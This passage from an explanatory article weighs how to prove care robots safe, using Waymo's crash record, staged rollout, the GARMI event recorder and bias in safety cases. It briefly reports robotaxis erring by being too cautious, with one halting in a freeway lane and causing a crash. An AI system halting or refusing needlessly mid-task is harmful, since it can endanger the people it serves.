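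Requiring a trial without injuries is also a harsh test. A robot exactly as safe as a carer would have only a 5% chance of completing 64,000 dressings without a fall, and even one ten times safer would have a 26% chance of at least one fall. A fairer trial would randomly assign residents in the same homes to be dressed by robot or by hand, and count injuries the same way in both groups. It would also provide the missing human rate, but would usually take more dressings because both rates would be uncertain.

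### Waymo's record against human drivers

Robotaxis, which move among people who step into the road, drive badly or ignore signals, have already driven far enough to be compared with human drivers in this way. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, or about 3 crashes over the whole distance instead of 58.

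The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator and that anyone can examine. It adjusted the figures for human drivers to match where its cars drive. It also corrected the human drivers' rate of crashes causing any injury, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) caution that the data come from limited operating conditions.

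Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review of crash reports, supports the overall result. It covered 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. One car that couldn't continue stopped in a freeway lane, and in the crash that followed, a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Stopping would also be unsafe when a robot is halfway through lifting someone.

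The same record shows why a good average isn't enough. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. The company said it had updated the software in all affected vehicles by November 2025, but most of the known violations came later, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, and the regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked.

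Human backup didn't always help either. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a police officer signalled a Waymo to stop, but passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it drove forward into a collision. A care robot also has to keep track of what it can no longer see, such as a thumb hidden by a sleeve.

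### What care can copy from robotaxis

Care providers could copy Waymo's staged expansion. The company first tests in a new city with a specialist on board, then carries only employees, and finally opens the service to the public. A dressing robot could begin with healthy staff, move on to residents with a carer beside them, and then work with a carer in the next room. Each stage should continue until the provider has collected a planned amount of evidence, however long that takes.

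Compulsory incident reports would also help. Waymo must report even crashes that cause only minor damage, so outsiders can check its calculations. But in the Japanese survey, few care facilities told manufacturers about near misses.

But evidence will accumulate much more slowly for care robots than for robotaxis. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a robotaxi would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, which means its fleet covers 14 million miles in about a month. In the cardigan example, about 530 homes would have to use the same software to collect enough evidence about fractures in that time.

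Another difference is that a dressing robot touches someone every time it works. A robotaxi should never touch a pedestrian, so any contact counts as a crash, but somebody has to decide when a dressing robot's tug counts as an incident. The person being dressed is also frailer than most road users.

Care also has no common unit for comparing injury rates, like the mile in driving. Suppose a robot and a carer each injure someone once in 20,000 dressings, but the robot takes 15 minutes per dressing and the carer takes five. They are equally safe per dressing, but the robot appears three times as safe per minute of contact. The rate per completed dressing is more useful for residents, because they need to get dressed however long it takes. For a fall detector or a companion robot, the rate per resident per day may make more sense.

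The lack of a human baseline is probably the biggest obstacle. Road authorities have counted crashes and miles for decades, while care homes rarely count how often they dress or lift someone. Until they do, a maker can choose a baseline that makes its robot look safe.

### GARMI's event recorder

A robot can at least count its own tasks. *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorder for GARMI, a care robot from the Technical University of Munich. GARMI's latest version has two arms and a head on a lifting column above a mobile base (Schmitz, 2026). To design the recorder, the researchers interviewed people who would be involved with such robots, observed them at work, and analysed the ethical and legal questions. From this they derived four technical requirements, and then built the recorder.

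TUM's *Robotics in nursing care* explains that the recorder logs the whole interaction and turns it into a virtual reconstruction. MIRMI's *Responsible Robotics* says its purpose is to find out who is responsible if the robot injures a patient. The responsible person could be a caregiver, a doctor or a programmer. bidt's *Responsible robotics* points out that without such a record, an injured person would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. It suggests investigations like those after air accidents, where investigators reconstruct what happened and their findings help people keep trusting aviation.

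For the cardigan robot, a useful recording would include the camera images, the forces, the policy's planned movements, the software version and every action by a safeguard or carer. It should also cover uneventful dressings, because a record of accidents alone doesn't give a rate. Records of pulls close to the limit would be especially valuable, since these happen more often than injuries and could reveal a bad update within days. But the recorder can't detect a bruise that appears later, so someone still has to check the resident the next day and add the result.

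Recording people while they dress is a serious intrusion. The GARMI researchers aim to protect older people's privacy and anonymity, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study of cameras that detect falls in the bathroom, in which medical staff wanted to respect an older person's request to stop filming, while caregivers considered observation part of their duty. The researchers responded with software that analyses the positions of the joints and doesn't store the images. In a dressing robot, such software would protect modesty but might not record the bent thumb or torn skin that explains an injury. One compromise would be to delete the images after a day or two unless someone reports a problem.

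GARMI's recorder is a promising design, but the published descriptions of it don't include an investigation of a real accident. There is therefore little evidence yet that its recordings would be enough to establish who or what caused an injury.

### Whether safety cases invite bias

Someone whose job is to argue that a robot is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this concern about AI in general, and adds that safety cases are costly and may give false assurance. A dressing robot's maker could pad its safety case with trials of control policies other than the robot's own. The safety case would look carefully argued, and might convince a care home more easily than an advertisement would.

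Defenders reply that the bias exists anyway, and that a written argument forces people to state their assumptions and consider rare failures. A reviewer can then check which policy each trial tested. SACE also marks points in the argument where the maker has to justify its confidence, such as whether the list of dangerous scenarios is complete. This reply is convincing only if the reviewer is independent and has enough time and access to the data.

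Another reply is to make the remaining doubt part of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0, a method for assessing how confident people can be in a case that still has unresolved doubts. A case can be too weak overall even when each claim in it looks strong. If each of the six claims about the cardigan robot is 95% likely to be true, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

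A care home could reduce the bias further by deciding before the trial what injury rate it would accept, and by paying a second team to argue that the robot is unsafe. That team would probably start with the claim about 15 N. The extra review would add to the cost, but a safety case for one garment in one home is much cheaper to challenge and defend than one for a general-purpose humanoid.
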